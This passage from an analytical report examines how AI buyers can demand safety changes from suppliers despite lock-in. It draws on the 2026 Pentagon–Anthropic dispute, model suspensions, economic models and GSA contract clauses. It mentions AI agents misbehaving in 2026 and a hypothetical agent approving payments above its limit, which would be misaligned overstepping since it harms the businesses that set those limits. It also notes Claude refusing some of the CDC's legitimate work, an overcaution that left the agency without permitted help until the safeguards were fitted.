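Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because the worms produced most of the complaints and the threat to Microsoft's reputation. The case also fits part of Anderson's theory, which predicts that a supplier will neglect security while competing for a market and may add it later. The market power that had helped Microsoft sell insecure software later helped it impose a safer version. By 2004 Windows was so widespread that software makers had to repair their programs to suit SP2. If a small supplier had broken as many programs, their makers might have dropped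 it.

### What carries over to AI models

In these cases, much of the delay came before anyone set a date. Microsoft decided to block macros from the internet almost 23 years after Melissa, but it had resumed rolling out the block within six months of announcing it. For SHA-1, Microsoft set a deadline more than eight years after Wang's result, and carrying out the change took about three and a half more. An AI supplier that waits for its customers to be ready may wait a long time, because they have little reason to prepare for a change that has no date. All four cases ended in a change, but fixes that suppliers abandoned leave less of a record, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often late fixes succeed.

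Microsoft could tell customers fairly precisely what SP2 would do. The firewall blocked certain traffic, and an administrator could open a path for a program that needed it. A supplier whose model begins to abstain more often can't list everything that will break, because what breaks depends on each customer's prompts and documents, so customers have to run their own tests. The failures may also be harder to see. A program that the firewall blocked usually stopped working, whereas the claims office's software could hide the new model's abstentions by repeating the question.

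Loosely defined behaviour has one advantage, which is that a language model can often cope with instructions written for another model. A card terminal that can't read a new certificate, by contrast, is useless until somebody replaces it. Much of a business's software may therefore survive a change that would have broken an older kind of system. The exceptions will tend to be rigid steps such as the claims office's two-outcome software.

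AI versions also change much faster. Windows XP was almost three years old when SP2 came out, while suppliers of hosted models often retire a version after about a year. A business is therefore unlikely to depend on one model for as long as South Korea depended on ActiveX. Its procedures can still outlast the model, as the Korean banks' procedures outlasted ActiveX.

The largest difference is that a supplier can add a safeguard to a hosted model for every customer at once, without any of them installing anything. In 2005, businesses could choose not to install SP2, and three-quarters of corporate XP machines went without it. Hosting removes the installation step, which was the slowest in the SP2 case, but customers can't test the change in their own time unless the supplier offers a preview or keeps the old version available for a while. Businesses that run open-weight models on their own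 machines still decide whether and when to install updates, as Windows users did.

Central control makes a safeguard as easy to withdraw as to introduce. Microsoft reversed its macro block within months of starting to roll it out, and Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard the day after critics objected to it. The pressure to withdraw a safeguard may also be more one-sided with AI models than it was with Windows. The worms gave Microsoft's customers reason to complain about the old version of Windows as loudly as they later did about the new one. When a model gives a wrong answer without any sign of the error, users have no such reason to complain until somebody checks the answer.

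## What buyers did when safeguards and safety were at issue in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems after it failed to agree with Anthropic on safeguards. The military had built Claude deep into its work, so the case is good evidence of whether a buyer that has heavily adapted its work to a model can still leave. But the Pentagon left because it wanted fewer restrictions, and it had powers that no ordinary business has.

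### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that followed the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors, including the software company Palantir, also built Claude into their own military products. Palantir's Maven system supplies intelligence analysis and helps choose targets.

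The contracts had always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon had changed its mind about terms it had already accepted; unlike the mortgage lender in the earlier example, it hadn't found a fault in the model.

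The Pentagon's leaders discovered late how much they depended on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts an interview with Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael worried that a safeguard might stop the software during the next operation, and raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael said it was a "whoa moment" for the leadership because they had no alternative. Until shortly before the interview in March, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Michael thought it had become so "deeply embedded" partly because rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

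### The threat and the designation

In mid-February an official told Axios that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic but would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. As an alternative, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat suggests the Pentagon wasn't sure it could do without Claude.

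Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and days later the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September.

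### How the Pentagon moved its work

Some users dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An investor said ten defence start-ups in its portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported.

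Classified systems took longer. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping the models was simple, and that the hard part was rewiring everything people had built around Claude, one connection at a time, and getting each replacement through security reviews. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department would need more than a month just to start moving the work that supported operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

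A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that month described resistance among officials, staff and contractors. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made.

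Others were "slow-rolling" the change, as one Pentagon technologist put it, because they were still creating workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. This was a reasonable gamble, since Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close". An official who saw an even chance of a settlement would expect half of any rebuilding to be wasted.

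Meanwhile, the Pentagon was bringing in rivals. OpenAI had announced a deal within hours of the break. In early March the department began asking 25 "power users" to compare models (The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 2026). By May it had agreements with eight AI developers, and Michael promised that it would never again rely on a single one (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

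On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move would then finish about a month after the department's own deadline.

Moving 90% of the work took about six months. At that rate, the whole move would take about seven, far less than Saunders estimated for certification alone. But Saunders was describing how long such a replacement could take, not forecasting when the whole department would finish. The Pentagon also controls its own approvals, so it could presumably put these first. A bank that depends on an outside regulator couldn't count on the same speed.

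### What officials and users disagreed about

In March, Michael and the people Reuters interviewed described the same move very differently. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael said that workflows were "very similar" across the leading models and that he expected little disruption. They disagreed less than this suggests, because Michael was mostly comparing the models, while the staff were thinking about the prompts, agents and approvals they would have to replace. In May, Michael said that connecting a model to classified systems took a lot of work, and that he couldn't easily have turned on a few other models.

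They also disagreed about which model was best. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The models had changed in the six months between the two statements, so both could be right. Neither person is a neutral source, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and the contractor worked with people who had only just become comfortable with Claude.

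Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or connect an inbox. Those limits would also slow down someone using Claude there, so the twelvefold gap doesn't measure how much leaving Anthropic slows work.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael didn't say what it counted. If it was the share of systems, the last 10% could have included the hardest ones. The Pentagon had also made at least one exception to the ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, could still use Anthropic's products. The agency's senior officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos,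 an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. The Pentagon therefore left Anthropic except where its own experts thought rivals couldn't do the work.

### Looking for the old model's mistakes

Switching to a new model doesn't change what users learned from the old one. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. She worried that staff would trust the new system too much at first. Power users, who had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best, would be the most exposed.

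Kahn's warning matches the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which players did worse after their AI helper became more accurate because it had started to fail on different boxes. Those players recovered because they saw the right answer soon after each decision. An intelligence analyst may not learn for months, if at all, that a summary left out something important. The possible damage depends on the task. Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot that summarised information than to an agent, and it couldn't fire a weapon. A person could therefore catch its mistakes before anyone acted on them, but that person would have learned which mistakes to look for by working with Claude.

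Kahn was predicting errors in March, not reporting ones that had already occurred. The risk would be the same if a hospital switched to a safer model, because its staff would still choose which answers to double-check based on the old model's mistakes.

### What two courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge said the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose such broad penalties.

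On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon kept moving its work throughout.

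One argument in court was about version pinning. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The district court found that it couldn't. The military in effect already had a pinned copy, because Anthropic had no way to change a model or shut it down after delivering it, and the Pentagon tested every new version before approving it.

The appeals court didn't think that was enough. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The point about pinning is sound, whatever one thinks of the designation. A fixed copy protects a buyer from surprises, but a buyer that needs to keep up with its rivals will want the next version, and will then depend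 on the supplier's choices again.

### What the Pentagon case shows about leverage

The Pentagon moved most of its work off Claude within about six months, even though Claude had been the only model on its classified networks, some of its staff opposed the change, and its approval process was notoriously slow. This counts against the strongest claims about supplier lock-in. Many businesses have fewer obstacles and would need less time.

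This case is weaker evidence about behaviour lock-in, because the Pentagon objected to two sentences in a contract and didn't need its new models to behave differently. Summaries from ChatGPT could go to the same analysts, in the same software, as summaries from Claude. If the Pentagon had wanted a model that refused to summarise unreliable intelligence, it would have had to change suppliers and also decide who would handle the reports the model didn't summarise.

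The Pentagon's ability to leave also did not get it the change it had asked for. Anthropic at first gave in to its pressure and dropped most of its restrictions, but it chose to lose the customer rather than drop the last two. It told the Pentagon that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. A supplier with such a reason for a safeguard may keep it even when the account is worth more than the safeguard costs. Anthropic could also afford to lose the account, since its share of American businesses was growing quickly in the same months, according to Ramp's figures.

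Hegseth also threatened Anthropic with far more than the loss of the Pentagon's business. If the mortgage lender leaves its supplier, the supplier loses one account. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government could frighten other customers away, which no ordinary buyer can do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Seventeen former national security officials who supported a rehearing similarly argued that the ruling threatened all defence contractors, according to an October report by Vincent (2026) on the news site DefenseScoop.

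State power also influenced staff inside the Pentagon. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the issue. A company's managers can give orders too, but those orders are seldom backed by a president's public deadline, and a department can often delay until priorities change.

Willing rivals mattered just as much, because an order to remove Claude would have been much harder to carry out if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits. How far the replacements differ from Anthropic on this is disputed. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported OpenAI's claim that its agreement had stronger safeguards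 than Anthropic's. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". On OpenAI's account, the Pentagon went to great trouble to replace one set of limits with another. But if Amodei is right, competition let a powerful customer get around a safeguard that one supplier had refused to drop.

In either case, easier switching wouldn't have made the outcome safer. The two limits mainly protected people outside the contract, such as Americans whom the government might monitor. Lock-in would have helped Anthropic keep the limits in place, as in the situation described earlier, where a cautious supplier benefits from its customers' reluctance to leave. A buyer that wanted stricter limits could also switch to get them, but only if some supplier offered them.

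A smaller dispute went better for both sides. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards didn't suit its work. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Anthropic could fit the safeguards to the agency's legitimate work without giving up anything it cared about.

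### Finding out what depends on a model

The Pentagon tried to find out how widely Claude was used only after deciding to remove it. It ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Tracing those dependencies is expensive. The appeals court accepted a complete ban partly because, it said, Hegseth could reasonably avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. A complete ban is simpler to order, but it removes the model from uses that nobody objected to. A buyer with a narrower complaint, such as a model that guesses in one kind of claim, would want to change that use and leave the others alone. To do that, it needs a list of its dependencies on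 the model, which the Pentagon didn't have.

The Pentagon has since tried to make it easier to switch model suppliers again. An executive at Oracle, which sells cloud services to the military, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that defence officials were asking suppliers like Oracle to make their systems work together. In remarks that Defense One carried, the executive said the officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers instead of one. This reduces supplier lock-in, but staff may have to learn four sets of quirks unless each team uses only one of the models.

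### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, a government order suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Customers had no time to prepare, so the suspension tested how much they depended on the models.

The interruption to Fable 5 was an easy test for customers because Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier. They had barely begun to adapt their prompts and software to it, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before. Some had also held back from using it because of its safeguards and data rules. Customers were using Fable 5 again by early August, when Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards.

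Buyers did not visibly leave Anthropic in large numbers. The growth in Ramp's data covers a period that includes the suspension, though spending records would not reveal a company that kept its subscription but moved its most important work to OpenAI.

Suddenly suspending a model would do much more damage if it had been in service for a year. When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, Verint could at least plan its tests in advance. The Pentagon needed months to move, even though it chose when to start and kept using Claude along the way. If the mortgage lender lost its model overnight, it would have to either use an untested replacement or let applications pile up. The replacement might be more dangerous, since its mistakes would be harder to see than a backlog.

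### How buyers responded to misbehaving agents

In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed cases of their AI agents misbehaving. Buyers who cared about safety could have responded by changing suppliers, negotiating stricter contracts or giving agents fewer permissions. There is little sign that many changed suppliers for this reason.

The available surveys are poor at detecting whether safety concerns influenced buyers. VentureBeat didn't ask companies in its October survey why they had replaced a model, so worries about agents may have prompted some of the replacements. Its August research is more informative about permissions. Some companies wanted to impose their own controls instead of relying on their vendors', which is a response to risk, though it may have begun before the disclosures.

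Lock-in could partly explain why few buyers left, and it is probably stronger for agents than for chatbots. An agent that issues refunds or updates customer records depends on many other systems, each with its own connections and permissions. The Pentagon's developers complained specifically about losing the agents they had built. Lock-in can't be the only reason, though, because many businesses already paid both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have moved some work without finding a new supplier.

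Buyers may also not have been very concerned. A business whose own agent had behaved well might have thought the disclosures didn't apply to it, and managers may have expected occasional failures and planned for them. But the companies that wanted their own permission controls were evidently concerned, and restricting an agent is usually cheaper than replacing it. Suppose the mortgage lender's agent sometimes approves payments above its limit, which costs the lender $200,000 a year. If a $30,000 change to its payment software can block those payments, the lender doesn't need to spend $600,000 on a new supplier. Figures on switching wouldn't include its response.

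The third explanation is that buyers saw no clearly safer rival. Several leading suppliers had disclosed problems at about the same time, and a buyer that saw no safer option would stay with its supplier even if it had no switching costs.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If lock-in were the main reason, new customers would avoid the suppliers with the worst records while existing customers stayed. If buyers saw no safer rival, new customers would choose suppliers in much the same proportions as before, but worried buyers would still tighten permissions. If few buyers were worried, permissions wouldn't change either. The limited evidence best fits the explanation that buyers saw no safer rival, since some companies wanted tighter controls and many already had a second supplier, but it can't rule out the other two.

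### When rivals share the same fault

A threat to leave is useful only if the buyer has a better supplier to switch to. As explained earlier, the lender leaves when the harm it would avoid by switching exceeds the switching cost. If its agent causes $200,000 of harm a year and the rival's agent would cause the same, switching would avoid no harm. The supplier knows that the lender would then stay even if switching were free.

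Leading models could plausibly share faults, because their makers use similar methods and a weakness in those methods can appear in all the models. Michael expected models to become more interchangeable as they learned from similar uses, which would make it easier to change suppliers but give a buyer worried about safety less reason to do so. According to the district court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. By the government's own account, replacing Claude didn't remove the technical risk that Michael had described.

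A buyer may be unable to tell when one supplier is safer than another. Suppose one company's agent exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks and another's does so once in 20,000. A buyer that gave each agent 100,000 tasks would expect about ten incidents from the first and five from the second. But two equally safe agents, each averaging 7.5 incidents, would differ by five or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The buyer would need several times as many tasks to be reasonably confident which was safer, and by then both suppliers might have released new versions.

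The number of incidents a supplier publishes is an even worse guide to its safety. A supplier with more customers will have more incidents to report, and one that investigates carefully will find incidents that one that never looks would miss. If buyers moved to whichever company had published the fewest, they would punish openness, and suppliers would learn to publish less.

Using several suppliers protects a buyer when one of them withdraws a model, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the lender has two models check 10,000 applications, and each is wrong on 200. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about four applications, so nearly every mistake will show up as a disagreement. If half of each model's errors come from a shared weakness, both will be wrong on about 100. When both also give the same wrong answer, the lender sees no disagreement and approves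 or rejects those applications with more confidence than if it had used one model.

When all the suppliers' models share a fault, buyers gain little by threatening to switch. They can limit what the model is allowed to do, or press all the suppliers for the same change at once. The second option resembles the end of SHA-1, when the large browser makers announced similar deadlines, leaving website owners without a more lenient browser to turn to. A supplier that fixed the fault first could still win customers, but it would have to show them the difference, and their own records might be too small to reveal it.

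## How buyers and governments can keep the power to demand change

Buyers can prevent much of their behaviour lock-in by preparing for a different model before they need one. For example, the hypothetical claims office could allow a third outcome for doubtful claims at little cost before its software is written, but changing the software later to allow one would cost $500,000. Preparing this way doesn't make any supplier offer a safer model, so buyers also need ways to leave a supplier or hold it to its promises. Some harms call for rules that don't depend on buyers.

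### Building work that can accept a different model

Many companies connect their applications to AI models through a gateway, which is software that passes each request to whichever model the company has chosen. A company with ten applications and three model suppliers needs 30 connections to link every application directly to every supplier, but only 13 with a gateway. Adding a fourth supplier then takes one more connection instead of ten. The gateway can also block actions the company has forbidden, such as payments above a limit, whichever model requested them.

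But all ten applications now depend on the gateway. As engineers add prompts, routing rules and permissions in the gateway's own format, it becomes harder to replace. The company may be able to change models in an afternoon but still be unable to leave the firm that sells its orchestration layer, the software that coordinates models and tools. That firm may also supply models. In VentureBeat's August research, most enterprises that used OpenAI's agent platform called it their primary one. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its rules in plain files that it owns, or by running an open-source gateway, which its own staff would have to maintain.

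A gateway can also hide a safety improvement. To treat all models alike, it may pass on only the features they share. If one supplier adds a signal that its model is unsure of an answer, the gateway might drop the signal, and the claims office would see the answer without the warning.

Test suites need a similar check. The claims office's pass mark of 94% ruled out a more careful model because it counted abstentions as errors. The office could instead score each model by what its results cost. In that test, the old model made 60 wrong decisions, while the new one made 9 and abstained on 80 claims. If a wrong decision costs $200 and an adjuster spends $3 worth of time on each abstention, the totals are:

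old model: 60 × $200 = $12,000

new model: (9 × $200) + (80 × $3) = $2,040

The new model would still be the better choice if a wrong decision cost only $5. But the office has to estimate these costs, and it can easily leave out the ones its customers bear. It should also check where the "correct" answers came from. If staff copied them from claims the old model had decided, models will score higher for making the same guesses as the old one.

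A company should also keep its tests somewhere it controls. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November, the same day Anthropic was due to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A business that used both would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time as it needed them to choose a replacement model.

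Keeping enough people to handle abstentions is more expensive. At $45 an hour, two extra senior adjusters would cost the claims office about $157,500 a year. After a little over three years, the total would exceed the cost of redesigning the process later. The expense is easier to justify if the adjusters use their spare working hours to decide a sample of claims without the model, which keeps them in practice and shows how often the model guesses wrong.

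Regular trials of a second model make a buyer's threat to leave more credible. The mortgage lender in the earlier example would save $500,000 by moving to a safer rival, but moving would cost $600,000. Suppose it spends $40,000 a year running the rival's model on a sample of applications, and that keeping the prompts and approvals up to date for these trials cuts the cost of moving to $450,000. Moving would then save the lender more than it costs. The current supplier could leave at most $225,000 a year of avoidable harm unfixed without losing the account, down from $300,000. But the trials waste money if the rival's model has the same faults, or if the lender tests it only on easy applications.

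### Suppliers that invite competition

A supplier can sometimes gain by helping a competitor. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) studied a company with a new product that customers have to spend money setting up. If the product is worth $1 million to a customer and set-up costs $300,000, the customer would pay up to $700,000 for it beforehand. Once the customer has spent the $300,000, a sole supplier could charge almost $1 million. A customer who foresees this won't buy, so the supplier earns nothing.

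The supplier can solve this by licensing another company to sell the same product later. Competition then keeps the price down, so the customer buys and the supplier gets a share of the business. Farrell and Gallini found that such a commitment can raise a monopolist's profits when set-up costs are large, but that the monopolist can typically earn as much without it when those costs are small.

Farrell and Gallini wrote about later prices, and Shepard (1987) made a similar argument about quality in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*. Customers may doubt that a sole supplier will keep quality high after they have committed to it, and a licensed competitor gives the supplier a reason to do so. In the 1980s, for example, Intel licensed AMD to make its processors, partly because IBM wanted a second source for its personal computers.

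Open-weight models offer some of the same assurance, because the maker can't withdraw a released version or control its price. But the companies that host such a model mostly compete on price, speed and reliability. They all start with the same weights, so a model that guesses will guess on every host unless someone retrains it or adds a check around it.

Selling a closed model through several clouds does even less for safety. The lender can switch from Amazon to Google and still use Claude, but only Anthropic can release a version of Claude that abstains more. Intel's customers, by contrast, could buy from a second manufacturer that was responsible for the quality of its own chips.

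Other companies can retrain an open-weight model, which brings it closer to Shepard's case. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of them might suit the lender, but the lender would have to test it. A developer that releases the weights of its current models also may not release those of later ones. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

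Buyers can also bring in a second supplier themselves, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* models a buyer that keeps the option of using a new supplier later. The option can lower the buyer's future costs, but it also lowers the existing supplier's expected profit, which affects what that supplier does early on. An AI company that expects to lose half of a bank's work may put less effort into fitting its safeguards to the bank.

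### When a supplier makes leaving easier

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model (November 2026 version) to study why a supplier might make its AI model easier or harder to leave. A business adapts the supplier's model in one period and can switch to a new rival's in the next. The supplier chooses its fee and its "openness", which covers everything it shares that makes adaptation easier, from documentation to weights. Some of what it shares also helps the business adapt the rival's model. The business also learns from experience how the first model behaves, but in the basic version of the analysis, none of that experience carries over to the rival's model.

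When both suppliers charge the same fee and are fully open in the second period, the business stays if:

strength of learning × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the values in one of their illustrations. The units are arbitrary, and openness can't exceed 1.5.

| Strength of learning | Fee | Openness | First-period adaptation | Next period |
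|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Business leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Business stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Business stays |

When learning is weak, the supplier can't profitably keep the customer, so it shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is stronger, it keeps the customer by sharing much less. When learning is stronger still, it cuts its fee to encourage the customer to use the model heavily. The customer then gains so much experience with the model that it stays, even though the supplier shares more again.

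A government might respond by requiring full openness. In the last row, the business would then leave the supplier in the second period regardless of the first-period fee. Since the supplier would have no later revenue to protect, it would raise that fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period adaptation would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when the loss from such a change exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. Otherwise, the requirement does not reduce overall welfare and can improve it.

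They also found that the trap can disappear if the business can reuse its experience with another model. That is a reason to write tests that record what the business needs, since those remain useful after a switch. Subsidies for using AI can also backfire. In some cases the supplier raises its fee by more than the subsidy and shares less, so the business pays more and adapts less.

The model has no direct implications for safety, because in it the underlying AI models are equally capable and fixed in quality. Nobody has measured how strong the learning effect is in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing how teams that have used a supplier's model for different lengths of time perform on new adaptation tasks. A large company could run a small version of this comparison itself. If an experienced team needs 10 days to adapt its usual model to a new task, the company has little to fear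 from this kind of lock-in if a rival's model takes 12 days, and more if it takes 40.

### What a contract can enforce

The lender can't easily prove to a court that its model guesses too often. Farrell and Shapiro called this problem unverifiable quality. The lender can make part of that quality verifiable by writing a test into the contract. For example, the contract might require the model to abstain on at least 90% of applications that lack a necessary document. The contract would also need to limit abstentions on complete applications, because otherwise a model that never answered would pass.

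The test has to be large enough that an inadequate model is unlikely to pass by chance. A model that really abstains on only 85% of incomplete applications would pass a test of 50 applications about 22% of the time, but a test of 200 only about 3% of the time. The supplier also mustn't see the cases beforehand, or it could train the model on them. If a dispute is likely, an independent expert could hold the cases so that the lender can prove its claim without revealing them.

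The American government already gives its agencies similar instructions. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies to evaluate AI systems with their own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to access. It also encourages them to require vendors to meet performance standards before introducing a new version, or to restore the old one if the new one falls short. This requirement could help a buyer whose model has become worse, but a buyer that bases its standards on the old model's behavior could also use it to reject a safer version.

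The memo requires contract terms against lock-in, such as portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract and help with transferring knowledge. OMB (2024) also told agencies to take steps against lock-in under the previous administration, so the policy has survived a change of government. However, the 2025 memo doesn't apply to national security systems. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as ordinary word processors, and some of these are among the hardest products to switch away from.

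In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further with a new contract clause. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is very close to what the claims office wants. It is also evidence that large buyers can ask for such behaviour in a contract, though American agencies had already been using language models for years.

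GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreement, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its usual regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

Several of its terms concern facts that are easier to prove than a model's general quality:

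- **Changes:** a supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful.
- **Violations:** a supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
- **Testing:** an agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use.

A court can much more easily establish whether a supplier sent a notice on time than whether its model was careful enough. But, as Zava notes, the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. A supplier that never looks for such changes has nothing to report, so the agency's right to run its own tests matters more.

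The clause also gives agencies time to try a replacement. Before retiring a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to provide access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. That may be too short, since 36% of companies that had replaced a model said in VentureBeat's October survey that it took more than a month of engineering. If an agency buys through another company, that company may not control the retirement date. It must pass on the model maker's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor when it becomes available.

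Help with leaving is useful only if the buyer can get it. Under the GSA clause, if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier may have to pay costs of shutting down the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If the mortgage lender had a similar term and a $500,000 order, it could recover up to $125,000, just enough to make its $600,000 move worthwhile. But it would first have to show that the supplier was at fault, and it can't easily prove that the model guesses. A smaller payment that didn't depend on fault might give the lender more leverage.

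Buyers should also check what happens to their work when a contract ends. According to Zava, the clause requires suppliers to delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, unless the government tells them otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential information, but an agency that forgets to ask for a copy first could lose work it needs for the next model.

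The US government has more bargaining power than most buyers, but it still had to compromise on the AI contract clause that its General Services Administration (GSA) proposed. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an early draft would have let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the term Anthropic refused to accept from the Pentagon. The June draft dropped this wording and added protections for contractors. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause entirely.

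Some people outside the industry worry about how officials will use the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, that an administration could interpret the accuracy requirement broadly to advance a political agenda, though he thought the final version left less room for this than earlier drafts. The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The same terms could help an agency demand a more truthful model or a more politically convenient one.

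### JPMorgan's open letter

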